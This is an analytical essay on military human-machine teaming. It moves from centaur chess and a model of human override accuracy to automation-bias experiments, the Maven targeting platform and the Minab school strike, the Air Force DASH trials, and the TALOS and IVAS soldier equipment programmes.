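At the Reagan Forum, Work objected to full automation because "algorithms based on old data" would face a thinking adversary, according to the Department of Defense transcript. This is a good argument against a machine that cannot update, but a weaker one for relying on people, whose experience is also old data and who may be slow to revise it. A changing opponent therefore favours the human-machine team only while people adapt faster than the machine.

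Chess also gives quick feedback. A game ends in a clear result, and a player can check any move afterwards with a stronger engine. Stephen had learned from more than 10,000 engine games which programs to trust in which positions. After an air strike, investigators may need weeks to establish who died, and sometimes they never do. Slow feedback both makes a machine harder to improve and prevents operators from learning when to overrule it.

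The fastest engagements favour the machine because they leave people little time to think. At the same forum, Work described missiles arriving at Mach 6, or about two kilometres a second. One detected 100 kilometres away would arrive in about 50 seconds. Scharre thought a chess player with 30 to 60 seconds for a move added nothing to the engine's play. A ship's officer may also have dozens of missiles to consider at once. Staff officers planning an operation may have hours or days, so they are closer to correspondence chess players, who went on improving their engines' play for longest.

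The consequences of error can favour either keeping a person in the decision or leaving it to the machine. A mistaken attack may kill civilians or widen a war, whereas a bad chess move loses a game. A person who stops a few such attacks could be worth having even if they also block many sound ones. In missile defence, failing to fire is often the worse mistake, and a hesitant operator could lose the ship. Of the military tasks Work described, missile defence is thus the most like chess and the one where a human partner has least to offer.

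### Conflicting lessons from chess

Military writers have drawn different lessons from chess, partly because they were looking at different periods in its history. Elkus, writing for War on the Rocks in 2015, took from chess a division of labour in which the machine searches by brute force and the human evaluates the results with intuition and higher-level reasoning. He considered people limited and fragile, and computer systems narrow and often brittle. He thought that whether combining them would work in battle depended on how far the technology improved and how much risk the military would accept. He found it unclear how rivals would react, but warned that they might respond in kind.

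By 2020 the best chess no longer involved people. Andrew Lohn, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, acknowledged this in *What Chess Can Teach Us About the Future of AI and War* (2020) but doubted that AI would replace soldiers. He reasoned that people remained the focus of the chess world. A computer championship he visited had drawn three spectators, while millions watched the human one. Spectators' preference for human play is weak evidence about war, where armies need whatever wins.

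Lohn is more persuasive on how people behave when they face a machine. In the second game of the 2018 world championship, in which neither player could consult a computer, Fabiano Caruana surprised Magnus Carlsen on the tenth move with a neglected option that his computers had helped him find. The move may have been weaker than the usual ones, but Carlsen feared that Caruana was still following computer analysis. Seven moves later, Carlsen passed up what looked like a perfect combination and played safe. Lohn thinks a force facing superior computers might likewise retreat, or push the fighting into situations where little data exists. American troops could be in Carlsen's position if an enemy jammed their links to their own computers.

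He also expected AI to help the weaker side, as computers had helped chess players with the black pieces, who move second, find playable options that earlier generations had dismissed. That would be unwelcome for the United States and is hard to reconcile with the Third Offset, which relied on American personnel to get more out of AI than rivals could.

In 2022, Phillips-Levine and colleagues revisited the 2005 tournament and concluded that skilled use of algorithms would matter more than computing power. They argue that how well an operator must understand the machine depends on the time available. They imagine a program that detects refineries in a hostile country announcing maintenance while the country's oil tankers load late, and warns of economic blackmail. To judge that warning, an analyst must know which delays the program counted and how unusual they were. A pilot with a missile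 closing in has no time for such questions and needs to trust a proven system.

Phillips-Levine and colleagues illustrate misplaced distrust with a system that takes control of an F-16 when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. Early versions pulled up unnecessarily, so many pilots switched it off, and some kept doing so after it became reliable. Phillips-Levine and colleagues would remove operators who keep overriding a machine without cause. For the fastest tasks, then, they want a person who leaves the machine alone, which is hard to reconcile with a centaur whose human half makes the final decision.

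Elkus ruled out full automation, but Phillips-Levine and colleagues accept it when there are only seconds to act. Chess since 2005 suggests that the boundary between human-machine teaming and full automation will move as machines improve.

### When a person improves the result

Suppose that a machine recommends an answer and a person either accepts it or changes it. Four probabilities determine how well the pair does:

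- *m* is the probability that the machine is right.
- *f* is the probability that the person wrongly overrides a right answer.
- *d* is the probability that the person notices a wrong answer.
- *q* is the probability that, having noticed it, the person finds the right one.

The pair succeeds if the machine is right and the person leaves it alone, or if the machine is wrong and the person both notices and corrects the mistake. Its accuracy is therefore

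*m*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *m*)*dq*.

A person checking a machine's answers might override 5 percent of the right ones, notice half of the wrong ones and correct 80 percent of the errors they notice. If the machine is right 800 times in 1,000, the person overrides 40 right answers and corrects 80 wrong ones, which raises accuracy from 80 to 84 percent. If the machine is right 980 times, the same person overrides 49 right answers and corrects only eight wrong ones, and accuracy falls from 98 to about 94 percent.

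The pair beats the machine only when (1 − *m*)*dq* is greater than *mf*. This person breaks even with a machine that is right about 89 percent of the time. To avoid reducing the 98 percent machine's accuracy, the person would have to override fewer than about 0.8 percent of its right answers. A human partner can therefore become a handicap just because the machine has improved, which is probably much of what happened in chess.

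The calculation treats every mistake as equally bad, but in war some do more harm than others. Suppose the 98 percent machine recommends 1,000 attacks and the person can only block them. The person blocks 49 sound attacks and ten of the 20 mistaken ones. The pair makes more mistakes than the machine alone, but the person's vetoes still reduce the total harm if a mistaken attack does more than about five times as much harm as a missed opportunity. This is the best performance argument for Scharre's human fail-safe, and it does not require the person to be more accurate than the machine.

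Much depends on *d*, which will be low if the person tends to make mistakes on the same cases as the machine. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) derives the conditions that the correlation between human and machine errors must meet for a combination of the two to outperform either alone. These conditions can be strict, and current models did not naturally meet them on a range of real-world forecasting tests. Prompting the models to make different errors from people had little effect.

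*Mastering Human-Machine Warfighting Teams* (Ryseff, 2024) suggests designing programs from the start to make different errors from the soldiers who use them. The easiest way to build a program that finds roadside bombs is to train it on poorly hidden ones, which soldiers can already see. A program that found far fewer bombs, but only those that soldiers would miss, would help the team more. The military would have to judge such a program by the team's results, because the program would score badly if tested alone.

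### What experiments have found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the largest body of evidence, pooling 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together, a comparison no freestyle tournament made properly. Across 370 results, the combinations outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations but underperformed the better of the two partners by 0.23 (95 percent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

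Combinations lost 0.27 standard deviations on decision tasks, in which people chose from a fixed set of options, but gained 0.19 on creation tasks, such as writing or making images. The gain could have been chance, since it rested on only 34 results, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Approving or rejecting a target is a decision task, while drafting a plan of operations is closer to creation. If the pattern holds in military work, a centaur would do better at planning operations than at approving targets.

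Relative skill mattered even more, with combinations gaining 0.46 when people were the better partner and losing 0.54 when the AI was. One team ran the same experiment on different tasks, each with an AI that was 73 percent accurate. People who classified birds with 81 percent accuracy on their own reached 90 percent with the AI, so they must have corrected at least 63 percent of its errors. People who were 55 percent accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews reached only 69 percent with its help, less than if they had accepted all its answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse at a task are also worse at judging when to trust the machine.

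In more than 95 percent of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as in Work's centaur. Only three experiments assigned people and machines separate parts of the task in advance. Those experiments showed a small gain, but there were too few results to rule out chance. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference.

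These results are now dated. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) points out that most of the experiments predate today's leading models and that many used simple classifiers. The results also varied so widely that the average poorly predicts how any particular system will perform. The effect of relative skill is more worrying for the centaur, because AI has improved relative to people since 2023.

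Experiments with newer models have mostly found small gains or none from combining human and AI answers. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, compared GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, with more than 420 people on questions that ranged from specialist knowledge to spotting deception. In the main comparison, the model was right 68.9 percent of the time and a majority vote of the people 49.9 percent. A rule that used each side's confidence to choose between their answers was right 69.3 percent of the time. The people were right and the model wrong on only 8.9 percent of questions, so even a perfect rule could have gained only about nine points. The rule gained so little because the model was about as confident when wrong as when right.

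Xu and colleagues then took the questions on which the model was least confident and showed people its two likeliest answers. Human accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 percent, just above the model's 37.7. Most of the improvement came from people adopting correct suggestions, and their accuracy did not improve significantly when the suggestions were wrong. People also had no clear advantage in detecting deception, where they might be expected to outperform machines in combat. They narrowly beat the model on one of three sets of deception questions, by 83.3 to 81.7 percent, and lost on the other two by about eight and 16 points. The participants were members of the public, and trained intelligence analysts might do better, but a military could also use a stronger model than GPT-5-mini.

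*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) reports on a tournament for predicting the success of new ventures. Combining the best human forecaster's predictions with the best model's did not improve on the model's alone. The organisers merged finished forecasts, so they did not test whether people and models would do better by working together. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) tested this with people who managed stock using a model's advice. The average effect was mixed, but some participants used the model's reasoning to get better results than either they or the model got alone.

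The most encouraging result comes from medicine. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Groups that mixed people and AI models were more accurate than groups of only one kind, because people and models made different errors that cancelled out. The best groups contained several people and several models. An intelligence staff with a few hours to assess a report could work this way, but a single operator approving shots could not.

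In Axios' *An insider's view of "algorithmic warfare"* (2021), Work described a Pentagon war game in which less experienced officers with AI did better than veterans without it. Axios took this as a sign that people and machines together can be more effective than either alone. But as Work described it, the game had no AI-only side, so it shows only that AI helped the officers. Work was by then advising a company that sold AI to the government.

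### Automation bias in military decisions

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own judgment or other evidence should override it. It lowers *d* in the calculation above, and is one explanation for the Patriot air-defence system's shootdowns of 2003. Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, rejecting a machine's advice despite good evidence for following it, and it raises *f*. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, give the example of the American cruiser Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting correct information from the ship's Aegis air-defence system.

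In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested how readily about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, rely on such advice. Participants had to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they judged ten partly obscured aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice from what the researchers described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

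Reliance on the AI rose and then fell as people's knowledge and experience of AI increased. Those with the least background changed their answers about 20 percent of the time after AI advice, those with a moderate background 25 percent, and those with the most 16 percent. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. However, changing an answer can be the right choice. Participants averaged 53 percent in the practice rounds, where guessing would have scored about 50, so many had good reason to accept help. Better evidence comes from participants who had done badly in practice, whose responses to advice rose from about 50 percent accurate to nearly 70 percent as their background in AI increased.

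Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment in May 2025 with 236 US Army cadets at West Point. They call it the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the AI's advice, cadets followed it to a wrong answer in 3.9 percent of trials, against 9.0 percent for the comparison group. The rates were about 8 and 18 percent when counting only the trials in which the AI was wrong and adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores.

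The cadets also changed their answers almost twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested as when they described it as still in training, while the young members of the public hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the cadets' better judgment, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. Background in AI did not predict who followed wrong advice once they had accounted for the other differences. The public had also answered three years earlier than the cadets, before most people had used a chatbot.

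The experiment gives a less reliable measure of algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues report that when AI advice contradicted a participant's first answer, cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 percent of trials and the public in 45.1 percent. But 236 cadets completing five easier rounds each, with AI advice in about 44 percent of them, would produce about 519 trials with advice of any kind, and the analysis includes 516. It therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. Keeping a correct answer in those rounds would look like rejecting correct advice, so the true rate of aversion is probably much lower.

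People would also find it harder to stay vigilant with a real targeting system. The experiment's advice was wrong about half the time, whereas a military would field a system only if it were usually right. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people make more automation bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varies. If so, *d* falls as *m* rises, and people become less likely to notice the few errors that remain. Their skills may also fade. Margondai and colleagues report that in aviation, automation leaves pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakens their ability to diagnose failures and decide what to do next, which are the skills a human fail-safe needs.

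### If the machine does better alone

Ryseff accepts that badly designed teams can perform worse than an AI acting by itself. If that happens in combat, he thinks the Pentagon would have to either let machines act without human oversight or give up an advantage to adversaries with fewer scruples. He hopes to avoid that choice by building better teams, for instance by using early versions of AI in exercises so that soldiers learn how it behaves. He is more sceptical of explanations from the AI, which in his reading of the research make people defer to it without making the team more accurate.

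A military that keeps a person involved for moral or legal reasons has already ruled out letting the machine act alone, so the relevant comparison is between a person with AI and a person without it. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people performed clearly better with AI. Freedman gives a reason for human control that would apply however accurate machines became. Machines can advise on how to fight, he writes, but they cannot decide what would count as victory or which concessions might be worth making for peace.

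A person kept in the process to take responsibility must still be able to refuse the machine's recommendations. Axios questioned how free commanders would be to do so in a war that moved at machine speed. In an article for West Point's Modern War Institute, William Barry and Aaron Wilcox of the Army War College warn of "minotaur drift", in which officers under pressure gradually let machines direct them. Their example is Lavender, an Israeli system that generated targets in Gaza. They argue that its operators gave up oversight for speed. Kahn and colleagues dispute part of this history. They think early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and that the strikes reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. Training might correct an operator who trusts a machine too much, but it would not change the level of confidence that commanders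 had chosen.

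## How well have learning machines and decision aids worked?

Work listed learning machines and human-machine collaboration as separate categories, but the same software came to serve both. The main example is Maven Smart System, a targeting platform whose learning machines pick out possible targets in images and whose other tools help people decide what to do about them. Bloomberg's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that every American combatant command, the type of headquarters that runs operations in a region, uses Maven.

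Work had wanted learning machines to give warning as well as fast defence. At CNAS, he reported that AI specialists were convinced a machine could search large data sets for early signs of an operation like Russia's in Crimea in 2014, which used soldiers without insignia, known as "little green men". His example of fast defence was Israel's Iron Dome, which calculates where each incoming missile will land and does not fire at those heading for empty ground.

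Work's example of collaboration was the F-35's helmet display, which left the decision with the pilot. He said it would reduce friction, the military term for the small difficulties that slow everything in war, but would never remove chance. In an interview with Joint Force Quarterly (2017), he added that learning machines needed common data standards so they could share information and the operator could decide sooner.

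### From labelled images to a targeting platform

Maven grew directly out of the Third Offset. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, a study for Georgetown University, writes that Drew Cukor, a Marine intelligence officer, joined Work's Third Offset team in 2016 and argued successfully for focusing on AI. In 2017 Work signed the memo that created Project Maven and put Cukor in charge. At the time, the military had far more drone video than analysts could watch. Some drones filmed around the clock without anyone reviewing the footage, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from CSIS, a Washington think tank.

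Project Maven used computer vision, in which a model learns to recognise objects from examples that people have labelled. By December 2017 people had labelled 150,000 images by hand, according to the encyclopedia article *Project Maven*. The article also quotes Cukor's prediction that people and computers would "work symbiotically", which recalls Licklider's term from 1960. The military began using the models in Iraq, Syria and Somalia in December 2017, as Shabibi (2026) recounts in *Maven's dawn*. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over.

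The software became a decision aid largely through the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which wanted to connect intelligence more closely with artillery. Soldiers and developers revised it in 90-day cycles tied to the Scarlet Dragon exercises. When soldiers noticed that a change in the weather had made an algorithm less accurate, they worked with the developers to improve it. Probasco counts at least 21 participating companies.

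The Pentagon signed a $480 million contract with Palantir for the platform in May 2024 and raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion a year later. By then it reportedly had more than 20,000 users. CSIS estimates it now has about 80,000, but that figure relies on Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. On 9 March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg designated the system a program of record, which gives it its own line in the defence budget. DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026) reports that his memo set a deadline of the end of September for completing the change.

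### One target, from sensor to strike

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, demonstrated the system publicly in March 2026. According to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026), he said it replaced eight or nine separate systems that decision-makers had consulted every day. Suppose that a drone films a missile launcher on the back of a truck. Its path through the system would be roughly this:

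1. Drones, satellites, radars and intercepted signals feed a single map. Central Command, which covers the Middle East, used 179 data sources in 2024. The operator can compare one sensor with another but cannot see what all of them missed.
2. A computer-vision model finds the truck and puts a yellow box around it on the screen. An analyst can compare the label with the picture and reject it.
3. The operator clicks on the box to turn the detection into a proposed target. Staff must then establish that the target is lawful and rank it against others. The picture may show the launcher clearly, but it tells them less about who is nearby.
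4. The software ranks the aircraft or weapons that could attack, using such figures as distance, fuel and time to strike. The operator can compare the options and choose a different one.
5. The request goes up the chain of command. The commander sees a case that software and staff have already assembled, and can refuse it or send it back for more work.
6. The operator sends the order, watches the result through the sensors and records the damage.

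People can check the software more easily when the evidence is on the screen, as with a truck or a fuel figure, than when they have to judge what an object means. In October 2019 American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. Shabibi, drawing on Katrina Manson's 2026 book about Maven, reports that the software detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander called in an attack. Helicopters killed two men and blew off the arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If his account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, but nobody had established who was in it.

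A building can also become a target because an intelligence database lists it as a military site. That record may be years old, and the building may look the same from above even if its use has changed, so the analyst has to look for other evidence.

Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven, told Manson that large language models could help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions, develop courses of action, and find patterns in thousands of detections. Anthropic's Claude was the first to do this work in Maven, but the Pentagon has moved to replace it after a contract dispute. An analyst can check a yellow box against a picture in seconds, but checking a summary of thousands of detections could mean repeating much of the analysis. Scharre warns in CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026) that a language model might invent information, or select what confirms an analyst's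 existing beliefs about the enemy.

### Staff, speed and accuracy

The best-known figure for Maven comes from Probasco, who reports that a targeting cell of roughly 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of the American cell that handled urgent targets in the Iraq war. The earlier cell had more than 2,000 staff and a reputation as the most efficient in US military history. Probasco's team interviewed people who had built or used Maven and watched one development exercise, but did not test the two methods side by side. The exercises also used practice targets instead of an enemy trying to hide. The software very probably saves a great deal of labour, but this comparison cannot establish that it saves 99 percent.

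Evidence on speed is weaker. An anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which oversaw Maven's imagery work, told Manson that computer vision had made targeting ten times faster and that language models had added a fivefold gain. CSIS reports that the United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, ten times what had been possible before. That count doesn't show how many were the right targets. CSIS also argues that the system can speed up decisions without sacrificing judgment because users can check the AI's labels, but the opportunity to check doesn't show whether users actually check them.

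Maven correctly identified about 60 percent of objects and human analysts 84 percent, according to Pentagon data first published by Bloomberg in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's figure fell below 30 percent. Newer models are probably more accurate. Even at 60 percent, the software could be useful on video that nobody would otherwise have watched. Vaccaro and colleagues found that combining people with AI worked best when the people outperformed the AI, as the analysts did here. But analysts could correct Maven's mistakes only if they had time to look at the images themselves.

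Supporters also expected better targeting to spare civilians. Shabibi found no evidence that the early use of Maven in Somalia had reduced civilian harm, which rose after the software was introduced. Other changes in the campaign could explain the rise. A Maven official told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than America's higher-profile wars, so it is a poor place to isolate the software's effect.

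### The Air Force's experiments

The Air Force tested decision aids under more controlled conditions in 2025. Its Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) brought software developers together with battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons from a command post. CSIAC's *Air Force DASH Sprint Pioneers Human-Machine Teaming for Faster Battle Management Decisions* describes the first round, in April, as a two-week event to build prototype tools.

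DASH 2, held that summer, concerned a single step in targeting: choosing the best available weapon for a target that someone had already identified. Six teams from industry and one from the military built tools for it. According to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), the machines made recommendations in under ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as human-only teams. They were about as accurate as the people. One tool produced valid recommendations 70 percent of the time, and the department said one adjustment to its algorithm would have raised this above 90 percent.

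Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. No commander could compare that many, so the software would have to select a few, and the commander would make the final choice from those.

DASH 3, later in 2025, set a harder task. Seven teams, again six from industry and one from the Air Force, worked with American, Canadian and British operators on whole courses of action, such as how a bomber should approach a target and what refuelling, surveillance and jamming it would need. Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an Air Force article, gives these results:

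| | People | Machines |
|---|---|---|
| Time to produce courses of action | About 19 minutes | Under one minute |
| Share judged viable and tactically valid | 48 percent | 97 percent for the best tools |

The table compares the best machines with typical human performance, so it exaggerates the difference between an average tool and an average crew. Henley does not report how many plans each side produced or who judged them. The simulation could not fully represent weather, and staff had to announce events such as airfield closures manually. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some of the AI's plans as about "80% solutions" and treated them as a starting point, which suggests that a viable plan could still need work.

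Neither round's published results show whether a person made the machine's plans better. The DASH 2 demonstrations compared people alone with people using the tools, and the main DASH 3 figures compare people with machines. If 97 percent of a tool's plans are viable, a reviewer has little room to improve that figure. A reviewer who notices half of the bad plans and repairs 80 percent of those, as in the earlier calculation, would still lower the share of viable plans if they spoiled more than about 1.2 percent of the good ones. The reviewer could still help choose among viable plans, since a commander may prefer a slower attack that puts fewer crews or civilians at risk.

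### The war with Iran and the Minab school

The American air campaign against Iran began on 28 February 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons. On the first day, two American cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Primary School in the southern city of Minab. A United Nations fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 teachers.

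The Washington Post (2026) and The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a preliminary Pentagon investigation had found the United States at fault for the Minab school strike, with outdated intelligence the likely cause. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation that gives the fullest account of how the school became a target. People involved in the internal review told Bloomberg that military records still labelled the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Maven then recommended the site for attack on the first day, and some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site, an omission Bloomberg linked to staff cuts and decisions about the specialists' role.

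Other reports describe warnings that people missed or ignored. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform had alerts about old intelligence, but that staff, for the sake of "expediency", disregarded repeated warnings to verify it again. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that the military also missed a note identifying the site as a school. Some targeting experts hoped that connecting the military's digital systems would prevent such errors, which is close to what Work asked for in 2017.

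Officials have mostly blamed people. They told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and that Claude helps identify points of interest but does not directly create targets. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports the same from former military officials and others familiar with the campaign. According to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which summarizes Bloomberg's coverage, the Pentagon stresses that Maven does not select or remove targets by itself, that commanders decide on strikes, and that the software cannot correct the military's intelligence databases.

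Critics think the argument over whether people or AI made the mistake misses the larger problem. Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, say it is narrow to ask only whether an AI system mistook the school for a military target. Human Rights Watch (2026) argues that the attack violated the laws of war and could not be a blameless mistake, because the military had clearly failed to take all feasible precautions.

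The two sides' factual accounts are largely compatible. If Bloomberg's sources are right, people left a false record in place, and Maven's recommendation made it look more reliable than it was. Automation bias would explain why staff trusted the recommendation, but not why they disregarded automated warnings. Pressure to move quickly could explain both. Nobody has shown publicly whether a slower process using the same records would have spared the school. Bloomberg's sources said Maven cut the time needed to prepare target lists from hours to minutes, and those hours might have given someone a chance to notice the error.

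An official told CNN that the independent investigation reached Central Command in April, and that the Pentagon delayed it to examine failures going back years. The Pentagon had not published it by 23 October. Meanwhile, Central Command, the Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the system, which can now flag inconsistencies in the underlying intelligence and help analysts determine whether a building is in civilian use. These changes address the failure at Minab, but nobody acted on the earlier alerts.

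### Approving many targets

Army leaders hope that Maven will eventually let firing units make 1,000 good decisions an hour to strike or dismiss a target, or one every 3.6 seconds. If a cell of 20 people shared the work equally and only one person considered each target, each decision would get 72 seconds. An analyst could confirm that an image shows a missile launcher in that time, but checking whether an old record about a building is still true would usually take longer.

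The pace of the war with Iran is harder to interpret. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but staff can prepare targets in advance, and many people can work on them at once. The average does not show how long anyone considered a particular strike. A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that people who watched Stanley's demonstration wrongly concluded that AI was running the war.

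Scharre has become less confident that people can supervise military AI. In 2016 he thought they could remain moral agents and fail-safes while automation took over the technical work. Ten years later, in his article for CNAS, he expects that as militaries hand over more tasks, from analysing intelligence to choosing targets, people won't be able to supervise everything and will have to trust the AI. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 also warned that human approval might not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

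People can still exercise judgment over a large group of targets without studying each one at length. A commander can refuse any target whose record is older than a certain date, or require a civilian-harm specialist to review every building near homes or schools. In centaur chess the human considers every move, but rules like these may be the only form of judgment that works at this scale. They depend on staff doing the checks before the list reaches the commander. At Minab, staff reportedly skipped the checks, and a commander who saw only a recommended Revolutionary Guard facility would have had little reason to refuse it.

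The human role could shrink further. The former official told DefenseScoop that it would be "a big deal" if Maven began to carry out targeting itself instead of proposing targets for people to review. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* predicts that targeting software will soon select and engage targets without an operator in the loop, and argues that the Pentagon should then regulate the software itself as an autonomous weapon. Under the present definition, such a system doesn't count as an autonomous weapon if an operator must approve each strike, even if the operator has no time to check the target.

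## How did assisting a soldier differ from enhancing one?

Work's third category, assisted human operations, concerned the individual soldier or pilot, whereas Maven serves headquarters staff. At CNAS in December 2015, Work compared this assistance to a car that chimes when the driver drifts out of a lane. The chime helps drivers without changing them. Soldiers would get similar help from heads-up displays and perhaps exoskeletons, which are worn over the limbs to carry weight or add strength. Enhancement would change the soldier, through means such as drugs, implants or altered genes.

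Work said that adversaries were already pursuing enhancement, that this "scares the crap out of us", and that the United States faced a "big, big decision" about whether it was comfortable doing the same. He named no country or programme and gave no evidence. Breaking Defense's *Will US Pursue ‘Enhanced Human Ops?’ DepSecDef Wonders* (2015) described the adversaries as ahead in enhancement, which Work had not said.

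He was more cautious at Brookings a year later. He said he could "easily see" rivals genetically modifying soldiers to go 48 hours without sleep, but he no longer said they were doing so, and he said the United States was not. John Ratcliffe, then director of national intelligence, also published no evidence when he claimed in December 2020 that China had experimented on its soldiers to try to enhance them biologically.

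### The TALOS suit

The most ambitious attempt at assistance was already under way when Work spoke. In 2013 Special Operations Command (SOCOM) introduced the Tactical Assault Light Operator Suit, or TALOS, which the press called the Iron Man suit. According to the U.S. Army's *Special Operations Command leads development of 'Iron Man' suit*, the goal was full-body armour, superhuman strength, and computers that would show the wearer what was happening nearby. Sensors would track heart rate and temperature, and the suit might begin treating a wound. In the briefing *Tactical Assault Light Operator Suit*, SOCOM promised a first prototype for 2018.

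SOCOM gave up on the complete suit in 2019, after five years and $80 million. Breaking Defense's *SOCOM’s Iron Man Must Die, So Iron Man Spinoffs Might Live* reports that officials said the suit was too far ahead of what was possible, and a spokesman told Task & Purpose that the prototype was unsuitable for close combat. Armour, motors and computers all add weight, so such a suit needs more power, and the batteries that supply it add still more weight. The Cove, an Australian Army site, notes that General Electric built the first military exoskeleton in the 1960s and that no country seems close to an Iron Man suit nearly 60 years later.

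Exoskeletons with a narrower purpose have a better case. The Pentagon kept studying the devices because heavy loads injure soldiers and slow them down, according to the U.S. Army's *DOD Exoskeleton Technical Interchange Meeting focuses on reducing warfighter's load*. In 2018 Lockheed Martin was promoting Onyx, a powered lower-body suit meant to improve endurance. Defense & Aerospace Report's *CNAS’ Scharre, Lockheed’s Maxwell on Onyx Exoskeleton and Super Soldiers* (2018) includes an interview with its project manager. SOCOM likewise turned to small ankle and knee exoskeletons that a soldier could quickly take off.

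The command set aside about $16 million to keep testing more than a dozen technologies from TALOS. The most successful was new body armour, which special mission units were already wearing by 2019. It weighed the same as the existing plates but covered about 44 percent of the body instead of 19 percent. If grenade fragments struck the body evenly and the armour stopped all that hit it, nearly a third fewer would get through. Another spin-off, a shirt that cooled the wearer and monitored heart rate, was close enough to completion that one Special Forces commander offered to buy it.

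SOCOM's briefing described TALOS as a combat suit for operators on their most complex and dangerous missions, but Defense Media Network's *From “SOCOM ‘Iron Man’ Suit” To Hyper Enabled Operator* contends that SOCOM never intended to field it, so its cancellation was not a failure. The research did produce useful results, mainly in armour that needed no motor or computer.

### The IVAS headset

The Army tried to give infantry something closer to the F-35 pilot's helmet. Its Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS), which Microsoft based on its HoloLens goggles, combined night vision, thermal imaging, a compass and a map of friendly forces in one display. It could also show the view from the rifle's sight, so a soldier could aim without raising the rifle to the eye. The Army planned to equip more than 100,000 soldiers, at a cost of up to $22 billion.

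In May and June 2022 an infantry company tested the IVAS headset at Fort Bragg, North Carolina. The soldiers did two 72-hour missions with the headset and one with their existing equipment, and used both on three firing ranges by day and night. *Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)*, a report from the Pentagon's operational testing office (DOT&E), found that the company was more successful in its missions with the existing equipment. On the range where soldiers manoeuvred in pairs, they hit fewer targets with IVAS and took longer to engage them. Three missions are a small sample, but the test directly compared the same soldiers with and without the technology, and nobody has published such a comparison for Maven.

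Most of the soldiers reported at least one physical symptom, such as nausea, headache, eyestrain or neck strain. More than 80 percent of those affected had symptoms in under three hours, according to Stars and Stripes (2022). Soldiers also complained that the headset was cumbersome and unreliable, worked poorly in low light, narrowed their side vision and made it hard to tell friend from foe. The Army told BNN Bloomberg (2022) that "physical impairment" overstated the problem, but promised significant improvements in comfort and fit.

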